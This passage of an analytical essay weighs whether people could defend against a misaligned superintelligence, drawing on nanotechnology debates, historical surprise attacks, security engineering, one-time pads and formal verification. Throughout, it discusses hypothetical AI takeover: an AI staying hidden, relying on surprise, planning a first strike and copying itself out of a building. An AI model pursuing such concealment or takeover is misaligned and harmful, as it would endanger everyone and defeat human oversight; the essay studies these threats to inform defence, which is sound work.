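A third participant in the discussion quoted a later book by Drexler, *Radical Abundance*, which helps to show where the disagreement lies. Engineers find the strength of a particular grade of steel by pulling a sample until it breaks, not by calculating it from the laws of physics. They then use that measurement in the calculations for thousands of bridges. If nanomachines are similar, an AI would need experiments mainly to measure a small set of standard parts, and could design the rest by thinking. The delay would then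 depend on how many parts it had to measure and how often it had to revise them.

The Ottawa experiments provide evidence for both sides. Cowie and colleagues calculated how strongly the carbon pair bonds to the tool and to the silicon, and found the bond to the tool about 1 per cent stronger. Someone who had only those two numbers might have expected the carbon to leave with the tool, but in the laboratory it nearly always stayed on the silicon. A fuller simulation of the whole reaction matches the laboratory result, so a better calculation might have replaced this test. However, a designer with no laboratory would have had to know which calculation to trust.

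The inverted microscope may be a better example of what thought can do. Moriarty's team lost most of a year to unreliable tips, and later researchers avoided much of that trouble by swapping the roles of the tip and the surface. A superintelligence might have had that idea in an afternoon. Somebody would still have had to make the new molecule and learn to prepare clean silicon probes, and unavoidable waiting would limit how fast that work could go, as it does for any project.

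Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that the problem mostly requires thinking and that testing would not take very long. Cells and Freitas's calculation can't support that guess, because they are evidence about what is possible, not about how to achieve it. The slow progress of human research can't refute it either, since only a few small groups have ever worked on mechanosynthesis. But unexpected practical obstacles, such as the trouble with diamond, have mattered more than the theorists' designs suggested. That makes a timetable of days or weeks, starting from today's laboratories, hard to believe, though a few years with many automated laboratories is much harder to rule out.

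### What the example adds to the argument

People thought of molecular nanotechnology without help from AI, and Drexler published detailed designs for it in 1992. It is therefore a poor illustration of step 2, the claim that people cannot list a smarter agent's options. Defenders can already list it and watch for the equipment it would need.

The example is better evidence of headroom, meaning the distance between what people can build and what physics allows. Headroom matters to step 4, which requires that at least one of the missing options could win. If technology were already close to its limits, the options nobody had thought of would mostly be small variations on familiar ones. Feynman's lecture suggests that technology is not close to its limits, and that people can sometimes see how much room there is without knowing which inventions will use it. In 1959 he could calculate how small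 a library might become, but nobody then could have described a modern memory card.

The dispute between Drexler and Smalley bears on whether people can recognise a plan that works. Both were experts, and Drexler's designs had been in print for a decade, yet they could not agree on whether such machines would function. Neither was hiding results, because nobody had done the experiments. An attacker that had done them in private would know the answer, but defenders who obtained its plan might argue about it for as long as Drexler and Smalley did.

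Yudkowsky and Soares write that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical" to their book, whose takeover story deliberately gives the AI no general ability to build with atomic precision. They think a superintelligence would win without any such invention, though they also expect it to find something at least as powerful. Proving nanofactories impossible would therefore remove one example without refuting their main claim. But anyone judging how powerful the unlisted options might be has to rely mostly on examples.

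## Surprise attacks in military and intelligence history

After a famous surprise attack, investigators usually search the victim's files to find out what people had expected. Their findings are some of the best evidence on how defenders' lists of possible attacks fail. In most of the cases below, somebody had listed the attack, but the people in charge thought it too unlikely to prepare for.

### Pearl Harbor

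On 7 December 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and Washington expected war within days. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, the Americans had intelligence that Pearl Harbor was a possible target. But other reports pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier false alarms had made people less alert.

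The standard explanation comes from *Pearl Harbor* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation. She distinguished signals, which point to what the enemy will do, from noise, which points elsewhere. Several agencies held signals, but nobody at the centre put them together. Some got lost among signs of a Japanese advance to the south or into Siberia, some moved slowly through the bureaucracy, and secrecy rules held back others.

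An invented example shows how much this scattering can matter. Suppose that analysts think ten targets equally likely, and that a certain kind of report is three times as likely to appear if it names the real target. An agency with one such report about Pearl Harbor should raise its estimate from 10 to 25 per cent, and an agency with three independent ones should raise it to 75 per cent. If three agencies have one report each and do not share them, each stays at 25 per cent and none has much reason for alarm.

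American planners also had trouble believing that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling blames "a poverty of expectations", a habit of worrying about a few dangers because they are familiar rather than likely. Yet Japan had set a precedent in 1904, when it began its war with Russia with a surprise attack on the Russian fleet at Port Arthur. O'Rourke's *Strategic Military Surprise/Surprise Attack*, a 1983 review of two books on the subject, reports that the leader of the Pearl Harbor raid later asked whether the Americans had never heard of that attack.

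Part of the attack on Pearl Harbor was new. Schelling allows for "genuine novelty" on the enemy's side in a passage of the foreword that SKMurphy reprints. American officers had thought the harbour too shallow for a torpedo attack, but the Japanese had fitted their torpedoes with wooden fins so they would run in about 12 metres of water.

### Israel's "concept" in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Israel had watched both armies gather, and one of its intelligence officers predicted the attack several days before it began. INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute, lists the war among those in which the victim had reliable warning but misread it until the attack was under way.

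David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, explains in Engelsberg Ideas' *The making of an intelligence failure* why Israel misread the threat from Egypt and Syria. The head of Israeli military intelligence calculated that the two countries could not defeat Israel without new Soviet fighters and air defences, a belief Israelis later called "the concept". He saw no sign of these weapons, so he discounted an attack. Egypt also mobilised and demobilised its reserves several times, so that the real preparations looked like another exercise.

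Israeli intelligence had calculated Egypt's strength correctly but misjudged its goal. The Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, had made the same calculation and did not try to defeat Israel outright. He wanted to retake some of the land lost in 1967 and negotiate from a better position, and he did not need the missing aircraft for that.

Israel had also had a false alarm in May 1973. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, notes that Israeli commanders thought an attack more likely then than in October. When none came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility, and in October he could not persuade his colleagues, although he was right.

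Richard Betts, an American political scientist, uses cases like this to argue that no reform can abolish intelligence failures. The evidence before an attack is ambiguous, and most remedies cause new problems. If analysts always assume the worst, for example, leaders stop listening. General MacArthur's headquarters in the Far East warned Washington of a North Korean attack more than 1,200 times in the year before it came. *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* (Trujillo, 2012) describes a similar problem with appointing a devil's advocate, whose objections officials can ignore because they know that somebody had to make them.

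Forecasters who never give warnings can have an excellent record. Betts repeats a story about a British official who told worried colleagues every year from 1903 to 1950 that there would be no war. He was right about 96 per cent of the time, but missed both world wars. A good warning can also seem false afterwards if the defender mobilises and the attacker therefore calls off the attack.

### September 2001

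On 11 September 2001, 19 members of al-Qaeda with small knives, box cutters and pepper spray took over four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon. The official inquiry, the 9/11 Commission, concluded that "the most important failure was one of imagination".

But the Commission also found that some people had imagined very similar attacks. Its chapter *Foresight — and Hindsight* describes a 1995 intelligence estimate that named civil aviation, Wall Street, the White House and the Capitol as vulnerable. Planners of a military exercise considered a scenario in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped it as too unrealistic. In 1999 aviation security analysts listed suicide hijacking as a possibility but judged it unlikely. Like Israel's concept, their judgment was wrong about what the attacker wanted, because it assumed that hijackers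 would want to stay alive to bargain for the release of prisoners.

Betts disagrees with the Commission's emphasis. He thinks the main failure was that the agencies had not collected enough unambiguous information, according to Dujmovic's (2007) review of Betts's book *Enemies of Intelligence* in the CIA's journal. This diagnosis fits the record better, because someone had already thought of the attack but officials had little reason to rank it above hundreds of others. More imaginative analysts would have made the list of possibilities longer and might have made the ranking harder.

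The Commission's remedy includes more than imagination. It describes four steps that analysts had developed since Pearl Harbor: think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack, identify the signs that would precede the most dangerous attacks, collect intelligence on those signs, and adopt defences that would stop such an attack or at least give earlier warning. The second step makes the ranking easier, because analysts can start with a low estimate and raise it if the signs appear. But the method can only warn of attacks that someone thinks of in the first step.

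### The plan Israel had in 2023

On 7 October 2023, about 4,000 raiders led by Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence in about 30 places. They killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 250 hostages.

Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of Hamas's plan for the October 7 attack, under the codename "Jericho Wall", at least a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst warned that Hamas was training to carry out at least part of it, and soldiers watching the border kept reporting rehearsals. Military Strategy Magazine's *Michael Handel, October 7, and the Theory of Surprise* reports that officers believed the plan and training were real but thought Hamas incapable of such an ambitious attack. Days before the attack, Israeli intelligence assessed that Hamas could breach the fence in only a few places. The army apparently had no plan for defending against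 a large surprise attack. Yaakov Amidror, a former national security adviser, explained that "the army does not prepare itself for things it thinks are impossible".

The Israeli officers had the plan and lacked no scientific fact, but they failed to recognise that it could work because they misjudged how ready their own side would be. They assessed the plan against an alert Israeli army, which would have defeated it, but the units on the border were at half strength because of a holiday.

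Michael Handel, who taught at the US Naval War College, had described this trap decades earlier. A weaker side that cannot win an open fight is drawn to plans that work only if the enemy does not fight back. These plans are so risky that the stronger side doubts anyone would try them, which makes them less risky. The political scientist Wirtz built a theory on this idea in *Theory of Surprise*. He argues that complete surprise briefly turns war into administration, because an attacker who meets no resistance can use the distance and the speed limit to calculate when his trucks will arrive.

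Handel's reasoning would apply to a misaligned AI that was far better at planning than people but had few machines or weapons of its own. Such an AI would have good reason to rely on surprise, and a defender who came across its plan might well find it absurd.

### Surprises that depended on technology

In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. Security staff X-rayed it and found nothing, and it hung in his office for seven years. The carving contained a metal cavity with a thin membrane that vibrated when people spoke. Soviet operators beamed microwaves at the building, the vibrations altered the signal, and a receiver across the street recovered the conversation.

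A hidden microphone normally needed a battery or wires, and this one had neither. It gave off no signal unless someone aimed a beam at it. Much like the 11th-century gatekeeper with the cobalt brooch, the inspectors could examine the object closely without knowing what made it dangerous. A British radio operator eventually overheard conversations from the office by chance. Even after searchers found the device in 1952, Western engineers needed time to work out how to operate it.

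The atomic bomb is a more famous example but a less clear one. Japanese physicists knew the basic science of nuclear fission, but they lacked the results of a huge programme of experiments and engineering. They had advised their navy that even the United States would struggle to build a bomb during the war. When the physicist Yoshio Nishina inspected Hiroshima two days after the explosion, he quickly confirmed that an atomic bomb had caused it.

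Even the bug in the carving relied on physics that a good radio engineer of 1945 could have understood. Opponents who live at the same time share most of their science, so their wars probably include few cases of strong uncontainability. Yudkowsky had to imagine a war between the 11th and 21st centuries to find a clear example.

### Missing from the list, or listed and dismissed

Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, separates "situational" surprises, which come from a known threat that seemed improbable at the time, from "fundamental" ones, which nobody had considered possible. Bar, a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, classes Pearl Harbor and the 1973 and 2023 attacks on Israel as situational, and the atomic bomb and probably the September 2001 attacks as fundamental. The fundamental group includes both attacks nobody thought of and attacks that experts considered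 and ruled out, so the table separates the two.

| Attack | Had anyone on the victim's side listed it? | Why the victim was unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Yes, except for the shallow-water torpedoes | Other targets seemed likelier, and Japan could not win a long war |
| Yom Kippur War, 1973 | Yes | Egypt seemed too weak to attack |
| Carving in Moscow, 1945–52 | No | Inspectors did not know such a device was possible |
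| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Yes | Experts thought it could not be ready in time |
| September 2001 | Yes, but no agency had orders to watch for it | Hijackers were supposed to want to bargain |
| Hamas, 2023 | Yes, in detail | Hamas seemed incapable of it |

Only the carving clearly supports step 2 of the argument, that defenders cannot list all of a stronger opponent's options. The other examples resemble AlphaGo's move 37, a legal move that any spectator could have listed but hardly anyone expected.

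This count has limits because whether a list includes an attack depends on how broadly people describe the attack. The Americans' list included "an air raid on Pearl Harbor" but not "torpedoes with wooden fins". A list that included "someone harms us somehow" would cover any attack but would not help anyone prepare.

Hindsight also makes the lists look better than they were. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, adopts Betts's proposition that accurate signals always exist somewhere in the system before a major failure. An agency that receives thousands of reports will nearly always have one that matches what happened, even if nobody could have picked it out beforehand. The 9/11 Commission, in *Foresight-and Hindsight*, quotes Wohlstetter's remark that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear".

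Finally, these attackers and defenders had similar minds and mostly similar tools. An Israeli officer could imagine a raid with bulldozers and paragliders because he knew what those machines could do. A defender facing a much more capable attacker would probably fail to imagine more of the attacks.

### What the attackers gained

Surprise gave each attacker something it could not have won in an open fight, but most of these gains did not last. Wirtz writes that the first wave of aircraft at Pearl Harbor apparently suffered few casualties. By the time the second wave left, about two hours after the attack began, the Japanese had lost 29 planes. Six months later, American codebreakers discovered that Japan planned to attack Midway, and the US Navy sank four Japanese aircraft carriers there. Before the war ended, the United States repaired six of the eight battleships damaged at Pearl Harbor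 and built more than a dozen large carriers in shipyards that Japan could not reach.

In 2001 the surprise lasted only about half an hour on the fourth airliner. Passengers learned by phone what had happened to the other planes and attacked the hijackers, who were too few to keep control. The plane crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Within three months al-Qaeda had lost its base in Afghanistan. In 2023 Hamas's raiders hoped to reach the West Bank but got only about halfway. Israel then invaded Gaza, killed much of Hamas's leadership and tens of thousands of other Palestinians, and left most of the territory in ruins.

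Egypt did better because its aims were more limited. Israeli troops crossed the Suez Canal within about ten days and surrounded an Egyptian army, but the war led to negotiations, and by 1982 Egypt had recovered nearly all of Sinai. Surprise can also win a war if the victim has no reserves. Germany invaded Denmark on 9 April 1940, and the Danish government surrendered the same morning. Denmark regained its freedom in 1945 only because other countries had kept fighting.

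### Whether people could recover from a superintelligence's first strike

Yudkowsky expects no second chance, because he thinks a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. History gives this view some support. A capable planner would know why Japan lost, and would wait until it could hit the equivalent of the shipyards in its first strike. If the strike reached every country, humanity would be in Denmark's position, but with no allies left. A very fast mind could also do more with a short period of surprise. An AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person would have what amounts to about 200 days to think in the half hour the passengers needed to find out what was happening and act.

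There are also good reasons to think people could recover. They live on every continent, and many of their machines have no network connection, so a strike would have to succeed in thousands of places rather than in one harbour. It may fail in some of them, and the survivors will then know they are at war. An AI that waits until it is almost certain to win must also stay hidden for longer, which gives people more time to notice it. Attackers who rely on surprise have often planned the first day brilliantly but prepared badly for the months that followed.

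That last reason is the weakest, because the attackers in these cases were human. Wirtz argues that desperate planners overlook whatever complicates their plans. Before the Tet offensive of 1968, for instance, American analysts dismissed reports that North Vietnam hoped to start an uprising in the South, because they correctly judged that people there would not rebel. North Vietnam attacked anyway, and the Americans were surprised partly because they had judged the South better than North Vietnam had. A superintelligence should make fewer such mistakes. Defenders could not count on it to attack too early, and if they thought its plan would fail, the mistake would more likely be theirs.

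A simple model from the First World War, by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, shows how the attacker's ability changes the problem. Each side destroys enemy units at a rate proportional to its own numbers and to how effective each of its units is. It follows that a side's fighting strength is

effectiveness × (number of units)²

Suppose that 40 attackers face 100 equally effective defenders. Their strengths are 1,600 and 10,000, so the attackers must destroy more than 60 defenders by surprise to win the open fight that follows. If each attacker is four times as effective as a defender, the attackers' strength is 6,400, equal to that of 80 defenders, and they need to destroy only slightly more than 20 by surprise. If each is more than 6.25 times as effective, they need no surprise.

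The model is much simpler than a real war, and it leaves out new production, which decided the war in the Pacific. But it shows why the usual pattern of early success and later defeat may not hold for a superintelligence. Japan and Hamas lost once surprise faded because they were the weaker side in the fighting that followed. A superintelligence might not be weaker, depending on how many machines it controlled when it struck and how much of people's ability to make more machines it could destroy at the start.

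### Preparing to be surprised

In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) argued that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders do not believe the warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them. He therefore advised planners to ensure that whatever forces they had would be usable when needed. To help forces defending Western Europe respond faster, he recommended preparing firing positions in advance, altering the terrain and making units more flexible. A NATO study had found that reaching full readiness would take most of a week after governments gave permission. Klaus Knorr added that lower-ranking commanders should be able to make decisions in an emergency.

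These measures shorten the time an attacker goes unopposed, even if no one has predicted the date of the attack or convinced others that it is coming. Defenders still need some knowledge of the attacker, because prepared positions are useful only if they face roughly the right way.

Bar's cases suggest that recovery is slower when the victim had not been studying the attacker. Israel knew Hamas and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, very well and could use that knowledge soon after October 2023. It knew much less about the Houthis, who attacked it from Yemen, and took far longer to respond effectively. Similarly, American naval and military intelligence had very few people who could read Japanese when the country entered the war with Japan. Bar recommends preparing for unlikely enemies by keeping lists of warning signs and building up some basic expertise. Preparing for a misaligned AI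 might mean having engineers who can run a power grid by hand and investigators who already know how AI systems behave when they hide something.

Betts also thought that governments must learn to tolerate an occasional disaster, since they can reduce intelligence failures but not eliminate them. A country can follow this advice if it will survive most of its failures, but the advice doesn't help against an attack that nobody would survive to learn from.

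## Designing defences without a list of attacks

The preparations Betts recommended help a country survive an attack it did not foresee. Security engineers sometimes try to design systems that defeat such attacks outright, and in a few cases they can prove that a design does this.

### Thinking about failure

In *The Security Mindset*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) describes a habit of thinking about how someone could make a thing fail, where most engineers think about how to make it work. His example is an ant farm, a toy sold without ants. The buyer fills in a card with an address, and the manufacturer posts the ants. A friend was surprised that ants could travel by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

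Some of Schneier's readers objected that good engineers think about failure too. Another reader replied that engineers mostly consider unintended failures, such as a flood under a building, while security people consider deliberate ones.

An attacker can deliberately trigger a fault that would never occur by accident. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, describes a hypothetical program that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time, which allows about 10^2,400 different inputs. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, random inputs at a billion a second would not include one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one directly.

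Yudkowsky divides Schneier's security mindset into two skills. Ordinary paranoia means imagining particular attacks and adding a countermeasure for each. Step 3 of the argument describes all defenders as working this way. People with the full security mindset can also design a system so that an argument with few assumptions rules out whole classes of attack.

### Two ways to protect a password file

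A website has to check its users' passwords, and the simplest way is to keep a list of them. An ordinary paranoid imagines a thief reading the list, so she hides it in a protected part of the disk. In case the thief gets in there too, she encrypts the list and hides the key somewhere else. She could keep encrypting each key with another, and end up with seven keys in seven places.

If a thief had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each key, he would find all seven only once in ten million attempts. But a single fault that lets him read the whole disk would expose every key at once. If there is a 5 per cent chance of such a fault, the chance of losing the passwords is at least 5 per cent, however many keys there are. The extra code for hiding keys could itself contain such a fault.

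The website only needs to check passwords, so the better design doesn't store them. It stores a one-way hash of each password, computed with a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the website hashes what she types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file gets only hashes, which the login page won't accept as passwords, so the design no longer depends on nobody being able to read the disk.

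Yudkowsky would still hide the file, in case someone has secretly broken the hash. He would also have the website mix a salt, a different random string for each user, into the password before hashing it. A thief then can't use one ready-made table of common passwords against every account.

Yudkowsky suggests finding the remaining assumptions by writing them down as neutral facts. He would replace the hope that "nobody can guess the password" with two claims. The first is that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, so an attacker faces about 2^50 equally likely possibilities. The second is that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. That limit might rest on three other claims: the system rejects guesses less than a second apart on the same connection, the attacker gives up within a month, and he uses fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together, these allow about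 780 billion guesses. Even a trillion guesses would have less than a one in a thousand chance of finding a particular password.

With the assumptions written out, the designer can also find a gap by asking where each number comes from, without picturing any particular thief. The limit of one guess a second applies only at the login page. A thief with a copy of the password hashes can test guesses on his own computer, and at ten billion a second he would get through all 2^50 in about 31 hours. The designer can respond by requiring longer passwords or using a deliberately slow hash.

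### Perfect secrecy

A security proof shows that property C holds against every attacker in class A, provided assumptions B are true. This includes attackers in A whose methods nobody has imagined, just as the proof that a bishop stays on squares of one colour covers games nobody has played. But the proof does not cover attackers outside A, cases where an assumption in B is false, or harms other than the loss of C.

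The one-time pad is the clearest example. The sender and receiver share a key, which is a list of random letters, and use each letter in it only once. They number the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25. To encrypt a message, the sender adds a key letter to each letter of the message and subtracts 26 if the total is above 25.

| | First letter | Second letter | Third letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | R (17) | U (20) | N (13) |
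| Key | X (23) | M (12) | C (2) |
| Ciphertext | O (14) | G (6) | P (15) |

The receiver subtracts the key from OGP and reads RUN. An eavesdropper could try all 26^3, or 17,576, possible keys, but would get every three-letter message exactly once. The key LYJ turns OGP into DIG, for instance, and WYW turns it into SIT. The ciphertext therefore provides no evidence for one message over another.

The mathematician Claude Shannon made this precise in 1949. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, defines perfect secrecy by the condition

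P(message | ciphertext) = P(message)

In words, seeing the ciphertext leaves the probability of every message exactly as it was. To prove this for the pad, he uses Bayes' theorem:

P(message | ciphertext) = P(message) × P(ciphertext | message) / P(ciphertext)

Exactly one key turns a given message into OGP, and every key is equally likely, so P(ciphertext | message) is 1/17,576 whatever the message is. The overall probability of OGP is therefore also 1/17,576. These two terms cancel in Bayes' rule, so P(message | ciphertext) equals P(message). An eavesdropper who was 70 per cent sure that the message would be RUN is still 70 per cent sure after seeing OGP.

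Shannon's proof holds even if the enemy has "unlimited time and manpower", and unlimited intelligence would not help either. A superintelligence might guess from the military situation that the order was RUN, but it could have guessed that without intercepting anything. The proof also does not assume that any problem is hard to solve, so a faster algorithm could not undermine it.

Shannon proved that this kind of perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. If keys had only two letters, for example, there would be 676 of them, and an eavesdropper could rule out all but 676 of the 17,576 three-letter messages. The pad must be as long as everything the two sides will ever send, and somebody has to deliver it safely in advance.

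Most systems therefore use short keys and rely on the assumption that breaking them takes too much work. Pommerening points out in *Theoretical Security* that, outside Shannon's theory, almost no conditions have been mathematically proved to make a cipher secure. Even the lattice systems now replacing older encryption depend on problems that seem hard but have not been proved to be.

### How the pad fails

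Soviet spies and diplomats used one-time pads during the Second World War, but American codebreakers were still able to read some of their messages. Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, a US National Security Agency history, reports that as the German army approached Moscow, the organisation that made the KGB's pads produced about 35,000 duplicate pages. Light Blue Touchpaper (2018), a blog by security researchers, suggests that the Soviets thought using a page twice was safe enough. They sent the copies to users far apart, and according to Hatch (2022), none of those users could tell that their pages were duplicates.

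Using a key twice is dangerous because an eavesdropper can make it cancel out. Suppose the sender uses XMC again to send NOW, which becomes KAY. Subtracting KAY from OGP, letter by letter, gives 4, 6 and 17, which are also the differences between RUN and NOW. If the eavesdropper guesses that the second message was NOW, she adds the differences and gets RUN for the first. If she guesses YES, she gets CKJ and knows she is probably wrong. Many pairs of three-letter words would fit, but very few pairs of long messages would.

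The real work was much harder, because the Soviets had turned their words into a numerical code before adding the pad. The Americans had at first thought the system unbreakable and not worth the effort, and they began serious work only in February 1943. They found signs of reuse that October but did not read a message until February 1946. They eventually read at least parts of about 3,000 messages, which helped to expose the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs. The mathematics of the pad was still correct, but it depends on never reusing a pad, and the people making the pads had broken that rule under pressure of war.

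Other attacks work even when both sides follow the rules. If a general uses the pad to answer YES or NO, the length of the ciphertext reveals the answer. Shannon noticed that the enemy also learns that someone has sent a message, and suggested sending encrypted blanks when there is nothing to say.

An attacker can also change a message he cannot read. Suppose he has correctly guessed that OGP means RUN. He can add 1, 14 and 6 to the letters of OGP to get PUV, which the receiver will decrypt as SIT. The proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only secrecy. A receiver also needs to know that the message is genuine.

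### Guarantees in games

Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the whole system except the key. He compared this to the assumption in game theory that the opponent finds out a player's strategy. The player can prepare for such an opponent with a minimax strategy, which minimizes the player's worst expected loss.

Suppose a town has two gates and enough guards for one. An attack on the guarded gate fails, but an attack on the unguarded gate costs the town 3 million in the north or 1 million in the south. If the guards always stand in the north, an attacker who learns this will enter from the south, and the town will lose 1 million. The captain can do better by choosing a gate at random each night, guarding the north with probability p. The expected loss, in millions, is then 3(1 − p) from an attack in the north and p from an attack in the south. When p is 3/4, the expected loss is 0.75 million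 whichever gate the attacker chooses.

The captain has limited the average loss to 750,000 without predicting anything. An attacker who knows the exact odds can't do better, however clever he is. But he must not learn the choice for a particular night. The captain therefore needs real dice, because people who try to choose at random usually produce patterns that a clever attacker might find.

A minimax guarantee can also be true but nearly useless. If the town had 325 equally valuable gates and enough guards for only one, its best strategy would still let the attacker in 324 times out of 325. A good average is also little help when the town may not survive its first loss, and even with the best odds, an attack on the granary succeeds one time in four. And the calculation covers only attacks through the gates, so it doesn't help against a tunnel.

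### What formal verification covers

Computer scientists can prove properties of programs as well as ciphers. In formal verification, they write a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and prove that the program meets it for every input the specification covers.

This method was long too expensive for all but small programs. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Its 8,700 lines of code needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. At that rate, a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years.

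AI has made the proofs much less work to produce. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected this to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. He argued that an AI's mistakes would do little harm, because a small program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones. Defenders can therefore use a proof from an AI that they don't trust, or from one far more capable than they are, provided they understand the claim being proved.

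Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports similar work on the encryption of the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the instructions that the processor executes. One property they proved is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages.

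Proving properties of compiled code removes the need to assume that the compiler is correct. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. If the compiler makes a mistake, a proof about the source code may not hold for the program that runs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason for verifying the compiled program instead.

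Even so, each proof covers a limited area. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs show that programs will not crash or misuse memory when they receive data through 239 entry points, provided the data is smaller than 64 megabytes and the processor and operating system behave as the model of them assumes. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the Signal proof covers one-to-one conversations in a small test program, not Signal's whole library.

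Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about software that breaks an unwritten rule without crashing or setting off any other alarm. A bank's program, for instance, might let a customer send a neighbour minus €100, and so take €100 from her. A proof would catch this only if somebody had thought to specify that payments must be positive.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the difficult part has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and assumptions. For the Signal proof, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. That is 1/250 of the length of the proof, but still a lot to read without missing a mistake.

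### Looking for the false assumption

A proof lets defenders look for false assumptions instead of trying to predict attacks. This helps because a good design has few assumptions, and people can test them before anyone attacks. If a design needs 20 independent assumptions, each 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 82 per cent. With three such assumptions, it is about 97 per cent. Fewer assumptions are not always better, and Yudkowsky would rather have two true ones than one false one.

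People can test only the assumptions they notice. People who write proofs about software normally assume that a computer's memory keeps whatever the program puts there. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip could change the data in neighbouring rows. Within a year, others had used this to take control of a computer, and a flawless proof about the software would not have stopped them. A programmer who had never heard of the effect would have seen no danger in a program that kept reading its own memory, so this attack comes close to strong uncontainability.

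*Security is Mathematics*, a reply to Schneier, is more hopeful about hidden assumptions. It argues that universities have trained people to question them for centuries by teaching mathematics. One of Schneier's readers replied that mathematical systems, unlike most real security systems, are usually closed. He recalled a story in which Schneier protested "But that's cheating" when he first heard of an attack that bypassed a cipher instead of breaking it.

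A smarter attacker would probably be better than the defenders at finding assumptions they had missed. It could also make a true assumption false, perhaps by bribing someone in the factory that prints the pads. The weaknesses that AI models found in existing encryption in 2026 suggest that even assumptions experts have studied for years may not be safe.

Step 3 therefore fails as a general rule, because security proofs let designers block attacks that nobody has listed. But defenders may miss assumptions for the same reasons they miss attacks. How much a proof helps depends on whether the system is simple enough for them to find nearly all the assumptions. A power company with 5,000 employees is too complex for that, though a cipher may be simple enough.

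Yudkowsky, who also defends step 2, wants designers never to build an AI that searches for ways to hurt them, rather than finding better ways to contain one. Their safety then doesn't depend on the search finding nothing. He also prefers a list of permitted actions to a list of forbidden ones, because an action that nobody has thought of will be on neither list, and only the list of permitted actions will block it. This is good advice for whoever builds the AI, but too late for people who must defend themselves against an AI that someone else has built badly.

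### Whether a society can work this way

Yudkowsky's sequel to the dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, argues that nobody can add security to a finished system. Every part that an attacker can reach has to be robust, as does every part that interacts with it. OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, can't do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because its developers couldn't review that much code with the same care. For a new kind of product, Yudkowsky expects security to add at least two years or 50 per cent to the development time, whichever is less.

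A society is a finished system in this sense, and most of its parts interact. It also lacks a specification. "The program does not crash" is precise enough to prove, but nobody has defined "people remain in control of their future" that precisely.

Institutions sometimes use the same kind of reasoning. If a bank requires two signatures for a large payment, an employee acting alone cannot make a fraudulent one, whatever method they use. The rule assumes that two employees will not conspire or fall for the same forged message, and a very persuasive attacker would target that assumption. One of Schneier's readers wanted people to ask how somebody might misuse each new law. Another warned that treating everyone as a threat all the time would make life miserable, which is a drawback of extending such rules to everything.

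Most people have never needed to go that far. Schneier's *Mickens on Security* quotes the computer scientist James Mickens, who jokes that there are only two threat models, Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and not-Mossad. A good password and some caution with e-mail are probably enough against not-Mossad. A misaligned superintelligence would fall into the Mossad category.

A more realistic aim is to prove a few important properties of the parts that many others depend on. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests verifying widely used programs with fewer than 200,000 lines, while looking for quicker ways to protect larger ones.

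Some useful guarantees don't depend on software. A slow cable delays an AI copying itself out of a building, and a dam's gates can be too small to release enough water to flood the town below, whoever takes over the computers that open them.

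## Broad physical defences and the exchange over AI 2027

Clean indoor air protects people in a similar way, though nobody can prove that it is enough. Air filters work on any airborne germ, and they are among the measures in Buterin's July 2025 essay on *AI 2027*. The essay makes the fullest case yet that people can resist a superintelligence without foreseeing how it will attack.

### The charge against the scenario

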